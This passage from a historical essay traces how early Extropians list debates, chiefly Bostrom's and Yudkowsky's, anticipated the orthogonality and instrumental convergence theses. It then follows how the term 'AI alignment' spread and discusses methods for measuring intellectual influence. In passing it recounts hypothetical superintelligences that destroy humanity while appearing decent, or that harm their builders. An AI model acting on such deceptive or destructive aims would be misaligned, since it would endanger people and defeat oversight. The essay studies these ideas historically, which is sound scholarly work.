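Brown also worried about how a machine would extend its rules. It might reason from "harming humans is wrong" that killing cows is as bad as murder, and then blow up McDonald's to save the cows. Bostrom thought designers could easily prevent this by making the machine want to interpret its values as they had intended. When Brown said that a superintelligence would eventually see a need to amend its fundamental values, Bostrom asked what criteria it would use, because if it judged them by other values it held, those would be the fundamental ones.

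Yudkowsky's reply of 25 February differed from his December messages. He set objective morality aside and argued that an AI does not need initial goals. He considered goals as separate parts of a mind to be a quirk of human design. A machine's choices would follow from its knowledge and reasoning, and would change as these improved, so "an absolutely constant goal system is a chimera". He also allowed that an AI might serve joy or intelligence, or believe whatever its programmers told it, depending on its design and what it knew. This comes surprisingly close to the orthogonality thesis, but he did not think the goal would stay fixed as the machine became more intelligent.

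Bostrom answered that intelligent behaviour means purposeful action, so anything that behaves intelligently must have goals, though not necessarily emotions. A military commander could do his job well without feeling anything, but he would have to know what he was trying to achieve.

They then argued about whether fundamental values change. Yudkowsky said his own had gone from "eat and sleep and survive" to "serve humanity", then to bringing about a Singularity, and finally to "do what is right". Bostrom complained that the last of these had almost no content, and suggested that people's professed values are often more like official policies than real motives. Yudkowsky then asked him to define fundamental values in terms of the parts of a mind.

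On 3 March Bostrom responded with an imaginary robot called RatioBot, which lives on a computer screen. It has two components:

- a long list of possible states of its world, with a number giving the value of each
- a module that simulates every sequence of actions ten moves ahead and chooses the one leading to the highest-valued state it can reach.

RatioBotII is slightly smarter because an extra module looks further ahead and sets subgoals, but it has the same list of values. Bostrom called these values fundamental and the subgoals intermediary. In this design, changing the numbers changes the robot's goals without making it worse at planning, and improving the planner doesn't change the list.

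Yudkowsky next asked whether Bostrom thought his own fundamental values were true. Bostrom replied, "I don't understand that sentence." In December he had said that moral statements could be true. But a want is not a statement, so a cleverer mind could not discover that it was false. Yudkowsky still expected cleverer minds to correct their goals much as they correct their beliefs, and neither man persuaded the other.

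### Earlier doubts on the list

Other Extropians had made parts of Bostrom's argument in 1996. On 31 August, Dan Clemmensen defended his view that a superintelligence might destroy humanity "as a trivial side effect" of some other activity. He added that most goals are easier to achieve with more intelligence, so a superintelligence would probably seek more of it whatever its other goals were.

This second point belongs to a different thesis in Bostrom's 2012 paper. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones. Bostrom credits two "pioneering papers" from 2008 by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. Clemmensen had described one of these intermediate goals twelve years earlier. He thought the same reasoning applied to people, and cheerfully concluded that they should build the superintelligence as soon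 as possible.

Three days later someone asked the list whether a malicious ">AI", meaning a superhuman one, could be stopped. The writer thought that if it were the only one in the world, it could probably annihilate humanity within decades while seeming perfectly decent. The passage survives in Forste's reply, but the writer's name is missing from the archived copy. Bostrom used the same abbreviation in an essay the following year, but this is only weak evidence that he wrote the message, because transhumanists often used such symbols. A better way to identify the writer is to find the original message, sent at 11:47 on 3 September.

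Forste replied that a superintelligence would have many projects, and that a desire to destroy civilisation would interfere with too many of the others. Anders Sandberg had raised a different doubt in August, writing that it would be very hard to give an AI preassigned goals because a flexible AI would probably change them, perhaps towards whatever goals evolution tends to favour.

In December 1996, Lee Daniel Crocker argued in *Goal-based AI* (Crocker, 1996) for physical safeguards on any machine able to harm people. He did not mind if it "logically deduces that it should kill me", provided its hardware could not act on this until it had persuaded him to trust it. He agreed with Bostrom about precautions, but his machine goes wrong by reasoning from its premises, and he did not say that two equally good reasoners could want different things. In the same thread, Forste teased Yudkowsky for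 writing about "the Meaning of Life" as if there were only one. Yudkowsky replied that he had already explained at length the difference between a self-justifying goal system and "an evolved set of priorities".

Bostrom had been working towards the December argument. In *Predictions from Philosophy* (1997), he asked whether anyone could program a superintelligence to be good, and warned against assuming that it would have a human psychology. He imagined a machine with complete knowledge of itself and complete power to rewire itself. If its ultimate goal was pleasure, it would switch the pleasure on and ignore its work, but a machine whose goal was to solve a physics problem would have no reason to do this, because feeling pleased would not solve the problem.

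Elsewhere in the essay, however, Bostrom wrote that if there were a sound reason not to colonise space, every superhuman AI might find it and act accordingly. He offered this only as a possibility, but it suggests that he had not yet decided how far good reasoning would make minds agree. He revised the page in October 1997 and September 1998, so without an older copy we can only be sure that these passages existed by 19 September 1998.

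None of the 1996 messages states the whole thesis. Clemmensen wrote his message only about five weeks after the public archive begins, so the worries may be much older.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In September 1999 Yudkowsky still expected a superhuman AI to pursue the objective meaning of life, if there was one. His 2001 *Creating Friendly AI* instead treats an AI's goals as an engineering problem. He wrote there that AI and human psychology were likely to differ in ways that are "subject to our design decisions". By March 2003 he was warning about a machine whose only goal was paperclips.

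In December 2004, in the SL4 message about turning the solar system into paperclips, Yudkowsky wrote that he had been wrong about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs", or superintelligences. He blamed his habit of arguing with his parents and others who, when he was young, kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought they were wrong about humans, and defending the connection there had led him to claim that it also held for machines, where it did not.

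His phrase makes the old view sound firmer than it was. In December 1998 he hoped and prayed that a machine would converge on the right answers, and said he had no idea where it would end up if it didn't. He also wasn't expecting benevolence towards people in particular. Someone who relied on the 2004 message would know that he had changed his mind, but would have a simplified picture of his earlier view.

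Yudkowsky told the story at greater length in September 2008, in a series of autobiographical posts on Overcoming Bias. *That Tiny Note of Discord* describes "Eliezer1997" as believing that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right. Yudkowsky recalled that he began thinking about designing a machine's morality as a precaution, in case there was no objective morality for it to find.

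One subscriber had pressed Yudkowsky on this possibility in March 1999. The message *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* describes an AI that breaks its author down for spare parts. If meaning is subjective, the AI may be right to value this result and the author equally right to hate it, in which case the author should not help to build the AI. Yudkowsky had reasoned that the absence of objective meaning would not affect any decision, and the subscriber pointed out that it would affect the decision whether to help build the AI.

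Nothing in the 2004 message shows that the list or Bostrom changed his mind, though the dates make either possible. In it he mentions people on the Extropians list who "bugged" him about the question, and says only that he would have made the mistake with or without them. He didn't persuade everyone on the list, either. In January 2001 Spike Jones, another subscriber, was hoping that superintelligence would bring "super emotions" and that a super AI "would love us". J. R. Molloy agreed, and called it a perennial topic.

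### Skinner's warning

The historian Quentin Skinner gave the classic warning against searching for early versions of a later idea in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969). He was writing about political thought, where scholars often traced a doctrine back through the centuries as if it had always existed and only needed to be stated properly. A historian who already has the doctrine in mind can mistake a few scattered remarks for an early version of it, and may then criticise an old author for failing to develop a theory that the author never meant to offer.

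One of Skinner's examples is Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century writer who distinguished a ruler's role from that of a people making laws. Modern scholars had debated whether he held the doctrine of the separation of powers. That doctrine rests on an argument about how the Roman republic lost its freedom. People began to make that argument some two centuries after Marsilius died, so he could not have been contributing to it.

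Skinner also objected to describing an act by what it later led to. Petrarch cannot have thought he was opening the Renaissance when he climbed Mont Ventoux, though historians liked to describe the climb that way. Skinner proposed that nobody should say an author meant something the author could never have accepted as a correct account of what he meant.

Several critics thought Skinner had gone too far. Margaret Leslie, in *In Defence of Anachronism* (1970), argued that comparisons with later ideas can help people understand earlier ones. Bhikhu Parekh and R. N. Berki (1973) objected that Skinner's method suits a short text aimed at particular readers better than a large work such as Hobbes's *Leviathan*. They also argued that some ideas and questions outlast the circumstances in which they arose.

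Parekh and Berki's first point suggests that the method suits mailing lists well. An email usually answers a named person, often line by line, so a historian can see what its author was trying to do. Their second point helps those who look for forerunners. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a later paper from Bostrom's institute, describes the orthogonality thesis as a narrower analogue of Hume's 1739 claim about reason and morality. Although Hume was not writing about machines, it would be perverse to rule out the comparison when Bostrom makes a similar one himself.

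### A test for sameness

A reasonable compromise is to allow the comparison and ask for evidence on four points.

1. Both texts should make the same claim, and not just discuss the same topic.
2. The claim should have the same scope, covering the same range of minds and goals.
3. The authors should use it for the same purpose in an argument.
4. There should be a traceable link from the earlier text to the later one, such as a citation, a shared author or a reader known to have seen both.

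The first three points help establish whether the idea is the same. The fourth concerns influence, and two people can have the same idea independently. The test gives mixed results when applied to Bostrom's statements of December 1998.

| What Bostrom wrote | Is it the thesis? | Difference from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence may not imply being moral | In part | Denies one connection, where the thesis denies nearly all |
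| Clever people can be wicked, and no threshold need change this | In part | Covers levels of intelligence, but only good and bad motives |
| A sufficiently intelligent being should recognise good and bad | No | The thesis does not need this, and holds even if it is false |
| Acting on that knowledge is a different question | Yes | Little, although the 2012 paper has further defences |
| Designers should build in moral drives | No | This is advice that follows from the thesis |
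| The risk of a disastrous mistake is slim | No | The 2012 paper warns that possible does not mean easy |

Bostrom's 1998 claim is therefore close to the orthogonality thesis but narrower. It required only that at least one possible superintelligence have bad motives. The thesis is that almost every pairing of an intelligence level with a final goal is possible, which implies the 1998 claim but does not follow from it. If superintelligences could only be saints or tyrants, for example, the 1998 claim would be true, but the thesis Bostrom stated in 2012 would be false because no superintelligence could have counting grains of sand as its final goal.

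The meaning of "superintelligence" had also changed. In *FAQ*, Bostrom (1998) wrote that a superintelligence would far surpass any human being in "general wisdom", among other things. By 2012 he had restricted the thesis to planning and similar skills, which made it easier to defend, because a brilliant planner with terrible values is easier to believe in than a wise being with the same values.

Both times, Bostrom's purpose was much the same. He was arguing that a very clever machine would not necessarily be good. In 2012 he also combined the thesis with instrumental convergence to show why a machine with a harmless-looking goal could be dangerous. The December messages do not contain that argument.

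The link is easy to establish because Bostrom wrote both texts. The 2003 paper, which comes between them, uses paperclips as an example of an arbitrary goal for a superintelligence. The 2012 paper also cites Alexander Chislenko, another Extropian. It illustrates Bostrom's position with a passage by Yudkowsky, who had argued against that position in 1998. The passage describes magazine covers on which alien monsters carry off women, and Yudkowsky argues that the artists had assumed the monsters would share human tastes.

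The messages of early 1999 are broader in scope. By 24 February Bostrom was treating friendly, indifferent and hostile values as alternatives designers could choose among, and RatioBot's list could in principle contain anything. But he invented RatioBot to explain what a fundamental value is, and did not say that any list would work equally well at any level of intelligence. Finney had come closer to that breadth in December with his infinity of moral systems, though he was asking about the nature of morality, not what goals machines might have.

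By 6 December 1998 Bostrom had argued that superintelligence does not guarantee moral motives, and by March 1999 he had a model in which goals and planning ability vary separately. He did not generalise this into the orthogonality thesis until 2012. He was also not the first to separate goals from intelligence, since Hume had done so much earlier and I. J. Good had advised people in 1970 to watch a machine's motivation.

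Clemmensen's message of August 1996 raises the same problem for instrumental convergence. His claim matches one part of the later thesis well, in both content and scope. But he used it for nearly the opposite purpose, and nothing in his message connects it with Omohundro or Bostrom's paper. He deserves credit for an early statement, but there is no evidence that he influenced the later ones.

### Searching by meaning

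Reading a quarter of a million messages with an idea in mind is not practical, and text embeddings can shorten the work. A language model converts each passage into a list of numbers, having learned from a large body of text to give similar lists to passages that mean similar things. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as arrows:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

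The top line multiplies the two lists together number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line divides by the product of their lengths. In a simple example with two numbers per list, the historian's query is (3, 4), a message about machine morals is (4, 3) and a message about a broken printer is (−4, 3). Drawn as an arrow, each list has length 5. The first message scores (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 and the second (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0, so the historian would read the first one. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single number stands for a topic that a person could name.

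The Extropians explorer uses embeddings for its map but does not let visitors query them, so a historian would have to download the messages and compute new ones. They should first remove quoted text, since otherwise Bostrom's argument of December 1998 will turn up under Yudkowsky's name. Quotations whose originals are missing should go into a separate file so that they remain searchable. Dividing long messages into paragraphs also helps, because one sentence about motives may barely affect the embedding of a page about nanotechnology.

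The historian then writes several queries. One might be the 2012 definition, another might state the opposite view (that any sufficiently intelligent mind will discover what is right and do it), and a third might use the list's own terms, such as "SI" and "moral drives". The program ranks every paragraph against each query, and the historian reads the top few hundred, preferably with names and dates hidden. If a known example, such as "Understanding is not enough; the will must also be there", does not rank near the top, the search is probably missing other statements of the idea.

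This method can find versions of the thesis that share few words with the query. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Bill Hibbard wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, "seperates an AI's motives from its means to achieve those motives". He added that Yudkowsky made the same separation. Someone searching for "orthogonal", "moral" or "final goal" would miss the quoted sentence, but its embedding should be fairly close to that of the 2012 definition.

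Embeddings are much better at detecting a shared topic than at telling agreement from disagreement. "Superintelligence implies morality" and "superintelligence does not imply morality" differ by very little, so they are likely to have similar embeddings. A search will find the debate, with messages by Bostrom and Yudkowsky both near the top, but someone still has to read them to see which side each man took.

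Searching by meaning also makes Skinner's problem worse. A query taken from the 2012 paper favours passages that resemble it, and in 1998 Bostrom was the person most likely to have written them. Crocker's remarks about hardware and Finney's about programs will rank lower, even if they mattered as much to people on the list. If the model was trained on text written after 2012, that text probably often mentioned superintelligence, arbitrary goals and paperclips together, so the model may also place old messages close to one another because of connections that people made later.

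Using queries from the period reduces the first bias. A historian could start with Bostrom's messages of 1998, find the paragraphs most like them, and use those as new queries, moving gradually towards the words other subscribers used. Repeating the search from Yudkowsky's or Clemmensen's messages would show how much the results depend on the starting point. The best remedy for the second bias would be a model trained only on text from before 1999. Without such a model, the historian can apply the four-part test to each passage and ignore its similarity score, which measures closeness to the query, not what the author was trying to do.

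## Tracing how the term AI alignment spread

The problem of giving machines the right goals already had several names by 2014, including "Friendly AI" and "the control problem". "AI alignment" displaced most of them within about six years. The spread of a word from person to person, called diffusion, should be easy to study in this case because nearly everyone involved wrote online and most of them can still answer questions.

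In the usual account, Rob Bensinger of MIRI picked up the phrase "the value alignment problem" from an online essay that Stuart Russell wrote in November 2014. Yudkowsky adopted the phrase in 2015, and Paul Christiano, an influential younger researcher, was using it by 2016. If this account is right, almost everyone who now talks about AI alignment got the term at least partly from MIRI, which got it from Russell. The later steps are fairly well documented, but the first is doubtful.

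### Uses before November 2014

The words are older than Russell's essay. In *User-agent value alignment*, Shapiro and Shachter (2002) treated the user of a machine as a principal and the machine as an agent, which are economists' terms for someone who delegates a task and someone who carries it out. The two have different values, and they also see the task differently, because the machine can perceive and do only a few things. Shapiro and Shachter identified the conditions the user would need to trust the machine and proved that it is always possible to create them.

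This is recognisably the later problem, with a limited device in place of a superintelligence. The paper had little visible effect, with only 18 citations about two decades later. Russell may have read it, since it came from a symposium on safe learning agents run by the main American AI association, but nobody has produced a citation or recollection connecting him with it.

The charity evaluator GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), include a passage on how hard it is to write a utility function that would never lead an AI to unacceptable decisions. The passage is headed "Defining value", and no form of the word "align" appears in the notes. GiveWell's staff wrote them, so they are weak evidence of Russell's own vocabulary, but a note-taker would probably have written down a name for the problem if Russell had already had one.

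MIRI's papers from before 2014 occasionally described an AI as aligned with human values, but only as one wording among many.

### Which came first, the essay or the drafts?

Bensinger later checked old drafts of the research agenda MIRI was writing that autumn. The draft of 23 October 2014 used "Friendly AI", but by 20 November the authors had switched to "aligned AI". Before they adopted "aligned" as part of a name, they had already used it descriptively in phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers".

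Russell (2014) wrote *Of myths and moonshine* in reply to *The Myth Of AI*, a talk by Lanier (2014) published by the online magazine Edge. Lanier had argued that fears of superintelligence re-create old religious superstitions in technical language. Russell answered that the worry was about machines that are very good at pursuing a goal not perfectly aligned with human values. He wanted the field to build intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values", and said that even fairly unintelligent systems would require a solution to "the value alignment problem". He did not define the phrase or say where it came from.

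The date bibliographies give for Russell's essay, 14 November 2014, is the date of the Lanier talk he was replying to. If the essay had appeared that day, it would predate the MIRI draft by six days. But Edge's editor, John Brockman, evidently had no replies to print when he introduced the talk, since he wrote that he hoped to publish a conversation in response. A LessWrong reader regretted that Russell's reply had appeared much later than the others. MIRI (2014) was commenting on the conversation by 18 November, and LessWrong members were linking to Russell's reply before the end of the month.

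Russell's reply was therefore posted between 14 and 30 November, while MIRI changed its wording between 23 October and 20 November. MIRI could have taken the term from the reply only if it was posted by 20 November. An Internet Archive snapshot of the Edge page from 14 to 20 November might settle the question. If the snapshot of 20 November lacked Russell's reply, the usual account would be wrong about how the term reached MIRI, though not necessarily about whom it came from.

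### Did Russell name the problem?

Bensinger's own account does not depend on the essay. He recalls that Russell suggested the term to MIRI in 2014, before anyone had used it publicly. MIRI then chose "alignment" over "value alignment" so that people would not confuse the whole problem with the part of it that involves getting a machine to learn what people value. Bensinger also found the longer phrase confusing because it could suggest that humans and machines each have values and should meet in the middle.

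However, someone who hosted an event with Russell asked him about the term and reported that he said he did not coin it.

Both statements can be true. People often suggest words they have picked up elsewhere, and Bensinger said only that Russell suggested this one. Russell might also have understood "the name of the problem" to mean "AI alignment", which Bensinger described as MIRI's own variation. The person who asked him did not record the exact question or his exact words, so we can't tell which phrase he meant.

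Yudkowsky's version is harder to reconcile with Russell's denial. In his definition of AI alignment for Arbital, an online encyclopedia he helped to start, Yudkowsky wrote that Russell coined the term "value alignment problem". If Russell's denial covered that phrase, one of them is mistaken. In any case, the title of the 2002 paper already applies "value alignment" to machines and their users, which weakens Yudkowsky's claim, although Russell could have arrived at the phrase independently.

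Most likely, Russell proposed some form of "value alignment" in private that autumn and MIRI shortened it. The dates of the drafts fit this account, but they do not show whose suggestion MIRI was following. Another member of the community remembers Yudkowsky asking on Facebook for a good word for the field, but nobody has found that post either. If it dates from December 2014 or later, MIRI had not fully settled on a name when it changed the draft.

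### The paper that seemed to be lost

MIRI published the finished agenda on 23 December 2014 as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. People tracing the term later had trouble finding the agenda. One concluded that the original no longer existed anywhere online, and that a 2017 rewrite, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, had replaced it.

The original did exist, and a reply in the same discussion linked to it. MIRI's *Revisions* page, set up to make such files easier to find, lists three versions of the paper. The second, from June 2015, has light edits for a book. The third, which has the new title, dates from 15 July 2016, before the book came out in print in 2017. MIRI changed the title because it had begun a second agenda, on machine learning, whose name also started with "Alignment".

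On the day MIRI released its technical research agenda, somebody pasted the introduction into *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, so an outside copy was available all along. It includes the definition that later writers were looking for: a smarter-than-human system that "reliably pursues beneficial goals" is "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned". Christiano later quoted the same sentence from an Internet Archive copy of 3 January 2015, so the wording does not depend on MIRI's own file.

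MIRI now lists all three versions in one entry under 2014, with the 2016 title at the top. A historian who copied its first line would date the phrase "agent foundations" a year and a half too early.

The forum post also records the reaction of a reader who had found MIRI's older vocabulary of "friendly" and "unfriendly" machines silly and anthropomorphic. The reader was finding MIRI's claims more plausible, partly because the writing had improved. This is only one comment, but it suggests why a term that sounded like engineering had an advantage.

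The new vocabulary did not become standard immediately, even at MIRI. MIRI's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) still describes the organization's research focus as "the superintelligence control problem", Bostrom's phrase.

### From a research agenda to an encyclopedia

For the first year or so, Russell's wording spread further than MIRI's. On 8 December 2014, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge institute that Russell advised, summarised his essay in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014). The summary repeats "provably aligned with human values" almost word for word and without quotation marks. In April 2015, the introductory line of Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) said that Russell wanted machines to "remain aligned with human values".

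Russell also built a research programme around the phrase. In a later essay for Edge, he proposed that machines learn human values by watching people. A domestic robot that saw its owner make coffee every morning would learn that coffee is desirable in some circumstances, without coming to want coffee itself. *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar, 2016) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which funds work on risks from technology, backed his project "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning" with a recommended grant of $342,727. A set of his slides on the institute's site also has "Value alignment" as a heading. The slides are undated, but he probably prepared them around the same time as the later Edge essay, because the two share a lot of material, including a joke about moral philosophy becoming a major industry.

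On Arbital, Yudkowsky defined "AI alignment theory" as the overarching term for the field. He thought "control problem" sounded adversarial, as if the machine were already heading in a bad direction and people had to wrestle with it. He also thought "AI safety" made the work sound optional, when nobody has a separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that stay up. His 2016 talk at Stanford was called "The AI Alignment Problem: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start", and MIRI promoted it as his new introduction to the subject.

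Christiano remembers Bensinger proposing the term by email as a replacement for "AI control", and explaining that it referred to what Bostrom had called the second principal-agent problem, the one between developers and the AI they build. Christiano still preferred "AI control" for some purposes in 2016, but by 2018 he had renamed his blog from *AI Control* to *AI Alignment*.

In April 2018 Rohin Shah, a doctoral student at Berkeley, started the weekly *Alignment Newsletter*, which summarised new research. The Alignment Forum took its name that July. Wikipedia's editors replaced "motivation control" with "alignment" in April 2020, and in October Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* brought the term to general readers. By then Russell had largely switched to other terms. He tried "robustly beneficial" and "provably beneficial" AI, and the subtitle of his 2019 book refers to "the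 problem of control".

The term's meaning was also shifting. In 2018 Christiano defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants it to do, whether or not it succeeds. A participant in a later discussion complained that this gave an established term a new, narrower sense. Christiano replied that people at MIRI had often used the narrow sense, and pointed to the definition in their 2014 paper. He thought Yudkowsky's broad definition was "extremely bad", because it would cover almost any work that makes AI turn out well, including work that just makes it more capable.

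### Counting who had adopted the term

Historians of language usually measure diffusion with an adoption curve, which shows what share of a group has taken up a word by each date:

share of adopters = authors who have used the term so far / authors active so far.

Counting authors shows how a term spread better than counting posts does. Suppose 10 of a forum's 200 authors had used "AI alignment" by the end of 2015, and 150 of 300 had by the end of 2018. The share would have risen from 5% to 50%. If one enthusiast wrote 70 of the 80 posts that contained the term in 2015, counting posts would make it seem more widely used than it was.

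From the same dates, the historian can tell which author in each pair used the term first, and check whether the second replied to the first between those two uses. Nobody seems to have published such a study of "AI alignment", though the LessWrong and Alignment Forum archives would make one possible.

A count of who used the term would require careful cleaning. Quotations would need to be removed first, as in any count of who wrote what. After July 2018, anyone who names the Alignment Forum uses the word "alignment" without necessarily choosing it. Some people use the term only to object to it, like the commenter on *Don't call it AI alignment* who prefers "AI safety" and thinks "alignment" misleads people about what the issue is. That commenter should not count as an adopter, though the objection is good evidence that the term had become common.

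Text added later is a bigger danger. A blog's title normally appears on all its pages, so a post that Christiano published when his blog was called *AI Control* may now contain the words "AI Alignment". The online bibliography that lists Russell's essay has an AI-generated abstract of the Edge conversation. The abstract describes a consensus among the contributors that algorithms should be "provably aligned with human values", which was Russell's phrase. A program that dated the abstract to 2014 would wrongly count more than a dozen people as having adopted his vocabulary in a single week.

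### Novelty, transience and resonance

An adoption curve tracks the use of one word, but Barron, Huang, Spang and DeDeo devised a way to measure whether a whole pattern of language catches on. Their paper, *Individuals, Institutions, and Innovation in the Debates of the French Revolution* (2017, published in *PNAS* in 2018), used transcripts of more than 40,000 speeches by about a thousand speakers in the National Constituent Assembly, France's first revolutionary parliament (1789–1791). A program sorted the vocabulary into topics and described each speech as a mixture of them, such as 75% taxation and 25% the Church.

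The scores depend on how surprising one mixture is to someone who expects another. The measure, called Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

D(p, q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where p is the speech's mixture, q is the mixture the listener expected, and the sum runs over all the topics. It is zero when the two are identical. Each speech then gets three scores:

- Novelty is the average divergence of the speech from a fixed number of speeches just before it.
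- Transience is its average divergence from the same number of speeches just after it.
- Resonance is novelty minus transience.

A speech has high resonance if it departs from what came before and later speeches resemble it.

Suppose a mailing list has two topics, nanotechnology and machine goals, and every recent message has been 75% nanotechnology and 25% machine goals. Someone sends a message with the proportions reversed. Its novelty is

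0.75 log₂(0.75 / 0.25) + 0.25 log₂(0.25 / 0.75) ≈ 0.79.

If the messages after it are half and half, its transience is

0.75 log₂(0.75 / 0.5) + 0.25 log₂(0.25 / 0.5) ≈ 0.19,

so its resonance is 0.79 − 0.19 = 0.60. If everyone had gone straight back to nanotechnology, the transience would also have been 0.79 and the resonance zero.

Barron and colleagues found that the parliament as a whole favoured new patterns of speech. Speakers on the left introduced more of them, while those on the right tended to preserve old ones. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, reported that conservatives used familiar combinations of words to oppose change. Robespierre on the left and the abbé Maury on the right were typical of their sides. Simon DeDeo, one of the researchers, told the Santa Fe Institute (2018) that one lesson was that "individuals do matter".

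Institutions mattered too. Midway through the parliament's existence, committees that met away from the main debate gained the power to put proposals to it and settle business. Much of the new language came from these committees' meetings, which nobody transcribed for the archive.

The same difficulty is worse for "AI alignment" because MIRI settled on its new vocabulary in drafts and private correspondence, so the public record contains the result but not the discussion. The scores would also be poor at detecting a change of name. A topic model groups words that appear in similar contexts, and would probably put "Friendly AI" and "aligned AI" in the same topic. A post that replaced one with the other throughout would have a novelty close to zero, even though it might be the post that introduced the new term to the forum. To trace the name, a historian would have to track rival terms instead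 of topics, measuring each month's shares of "Friendly AI", "AI control" and "AI alignment".

Even then, high resonance would not prove influence. If the chair of a meeting announces that the next item is taxation, the announcement will differ from earlier speeches and resemble later ones, even though the chair has not persuaded anyone.

### Newspapers that led changes in meaning

Words can also spread by acquiring a new meaning. *Abolitionist Networks* (Sandeep Soni, Lauren Klein and Jacob Eisenstein, 2021) studied this in a set of nineteenth-century American newspapers, most of which campaigned against slavery. It represented each newspaper's use of a word in each period as a word embedding, which is a list of numbers. Newspaper A counted as leading newspaper B on a word if B's later use was unusually similar to A's earlier use, relative to its similarity to B's own earlier use.

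Any one word could produce a false lead by chance, so Soni and colleagues combined hundreds of changes and checked the results against randomised data. They then drew a network with an arrow for each pair of newspapers, weighted by how often one had led the other. Two newspapers edited by women led many changes: the *Provincial Freeman*, which Mary Ann Shadd edited for Black readers in Canada, and *The Lily*, a women's rights paper founded by Amelia Bloomer. Readers of histories that focus on the most famous abolitionist editors would not expect this.

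A similar study of AI would compare how MIRI's publications, Russell's group at Berkeley, Christiano's blog and LessWrong used many terms, including "alignment". It could show whether Christiano regularly changed what words meant for other people or did so only with "alignment". But the newspapers regularly printed a great deal of text, whereas Russell published only a few short essays on the subject in 2014 and 2015. That is probably too little to estimate how his usage changed from year to year.

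### Why coming first does not prove influence

All these methods establish order. If B used a word after A, B may have learned it from A, but there are other explanations.

Similar uses of a term may come from a common source rather than from one writer borrowing from another. *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes a 1976 article by the sociologists Randall Stokes and John Hewitt about keeping people's actions in line with what their culture expects. The post says this is "exactly" what "alignment" now means in AI. It reports no sign that Yudkowsky had read the sociologists, and suggests that he regarded the word as ordinary intellectual English. Similarly, Shapiro and Shachter used the principal-agent problem in 2002 and Bensinger used it to explain "alignment" to Christiano, but all three could have got it from economics, where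 it was already standard.

Events can act as common sources too. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014, and remarks by Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking soon put the dangers of AI in the news. Many people then needed a respectable name for the problem. If each of them had chosen "alignment" independently, some sooner than others, the adoption curve could have looked the same as if they had copied the word from one another.

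Private contact causes the opposite error by hiding influence that did occur. In November 2014 a LessWrong reader was struck by how close Russell's views were to MIRI's, and asked whether he had ever dealt with the institute. Someone answered that he had, and others pointed out that the 2009 edition of his textbook already cited Yudkowsky and discussed Friendly AI. So MIRI may have influenced Russell's thinking about the problem before he influenced its choice of words. A study that followed only the word "alignment" would find Russell's influence on MIRI but miss MIRI's possible earlier influence on him.

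The third difficulty is that people who talk to each other tend to be alike. Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas (2011) analysed this problem in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*. Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties, and contagion is the spread of behaviour from one person to another. They start with a question parents often ask, whether you would jump off a bridge because your friend did. If two friends both jump, one may have inspired the other. But they may also have become friends because both like taking risks, or both may have jumped because the bridge was collapsing.

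Suppose a trait that the researcher has not measured makes people more likely both to adopt a word and to talk to others who have the trait. Then one person's adoption predicts adoption by that person's correspondents, even if nobody has influenced anybody. Shalizi and Thomas showed that researchers generally cannot distinguish this from real influence using data on who is connected to whom and who did what when. Some researchers had hoped to solve this problem by looking at one-sided ties. They reasoned that if A follows B but B does not follow A, and B's choices predict A's better than A's predict B's, then B must be influencing A. Shalizi and Thomas showed that hidden similarity can produce that asymmetry as well.

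In an invented example, half the members of a forum want to publish in academic journals, and 60% of them adopt "alignment" because it sounds professional. Only 10% of the other half adopt it. Each member corresponds with one person from the same half, and nobody copies anybody. About 53% of members whose correspondent uses the term also use it, compared with about 25% of the rest. A correspondent's use of the term therefore appears to double a member's chance of using it, even though it has no effect.

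Knowing when each member adopted the term would not remove the illusion of influence. If the academically ambitious members also adopted it earlier, their correspondents would seem to follow them within months. Historians can correct for this by measuring academic ambition, for example by comparing only members who had submitted papers to journals. But this works only if they can think of all the relevant traits and find records of them, and the people who adopted "alignment" first were alike in many ways. They had read the same books, several lived around Berkeley, and most wanted AI researchers to take them seriously.

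Better evidence comes from documents in which people say where they got the term.

| Possible step | Order of use | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Shapiro and Shachter to Russell | Twelve years apart | None |
| Russell to CSER | One to four weeks apart | CSER names him and repeats his phrase |
| Russell to MIRI | Uncertain | Bensinger's recollection |
| Bensinger to Christiano | MIRI's paper came first | Christiano remembers the email |
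| MIRI to Shah | Over three years apart | Unclear |

Shah is a good test of the claim that nearly everyone got the term from MIRI. He was studying in Russell's group, which did its own work on the subject. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues published *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which formally defines "the value alignment problem". Shah could have taken the term for his newsletter from that work rather than from MIRI. But he also read LessWrong and Christiano's blog, and he called it the *Alignment Newsletter*, without "value".

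When two copies of a manuscript share an unusual mistake, scholars infer that one scribe probably copied the other, or that both copied a third. By the same reasoning, a writer who says "value alignment" probably learned the term from Russell's circle, and one who says "AI alignment" probably learned it from MIRI's. The inference is weaker here than with manuscripts, because anyone might shorten a phrase. But it agrees with Bensinger's explanation of why MIRI dropped "value", and it supports a modest version of the usual account, in which MIRI named the field and Russell probably supplied the noun "alignment".

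## Measuring who shaped the discussion from reply networks

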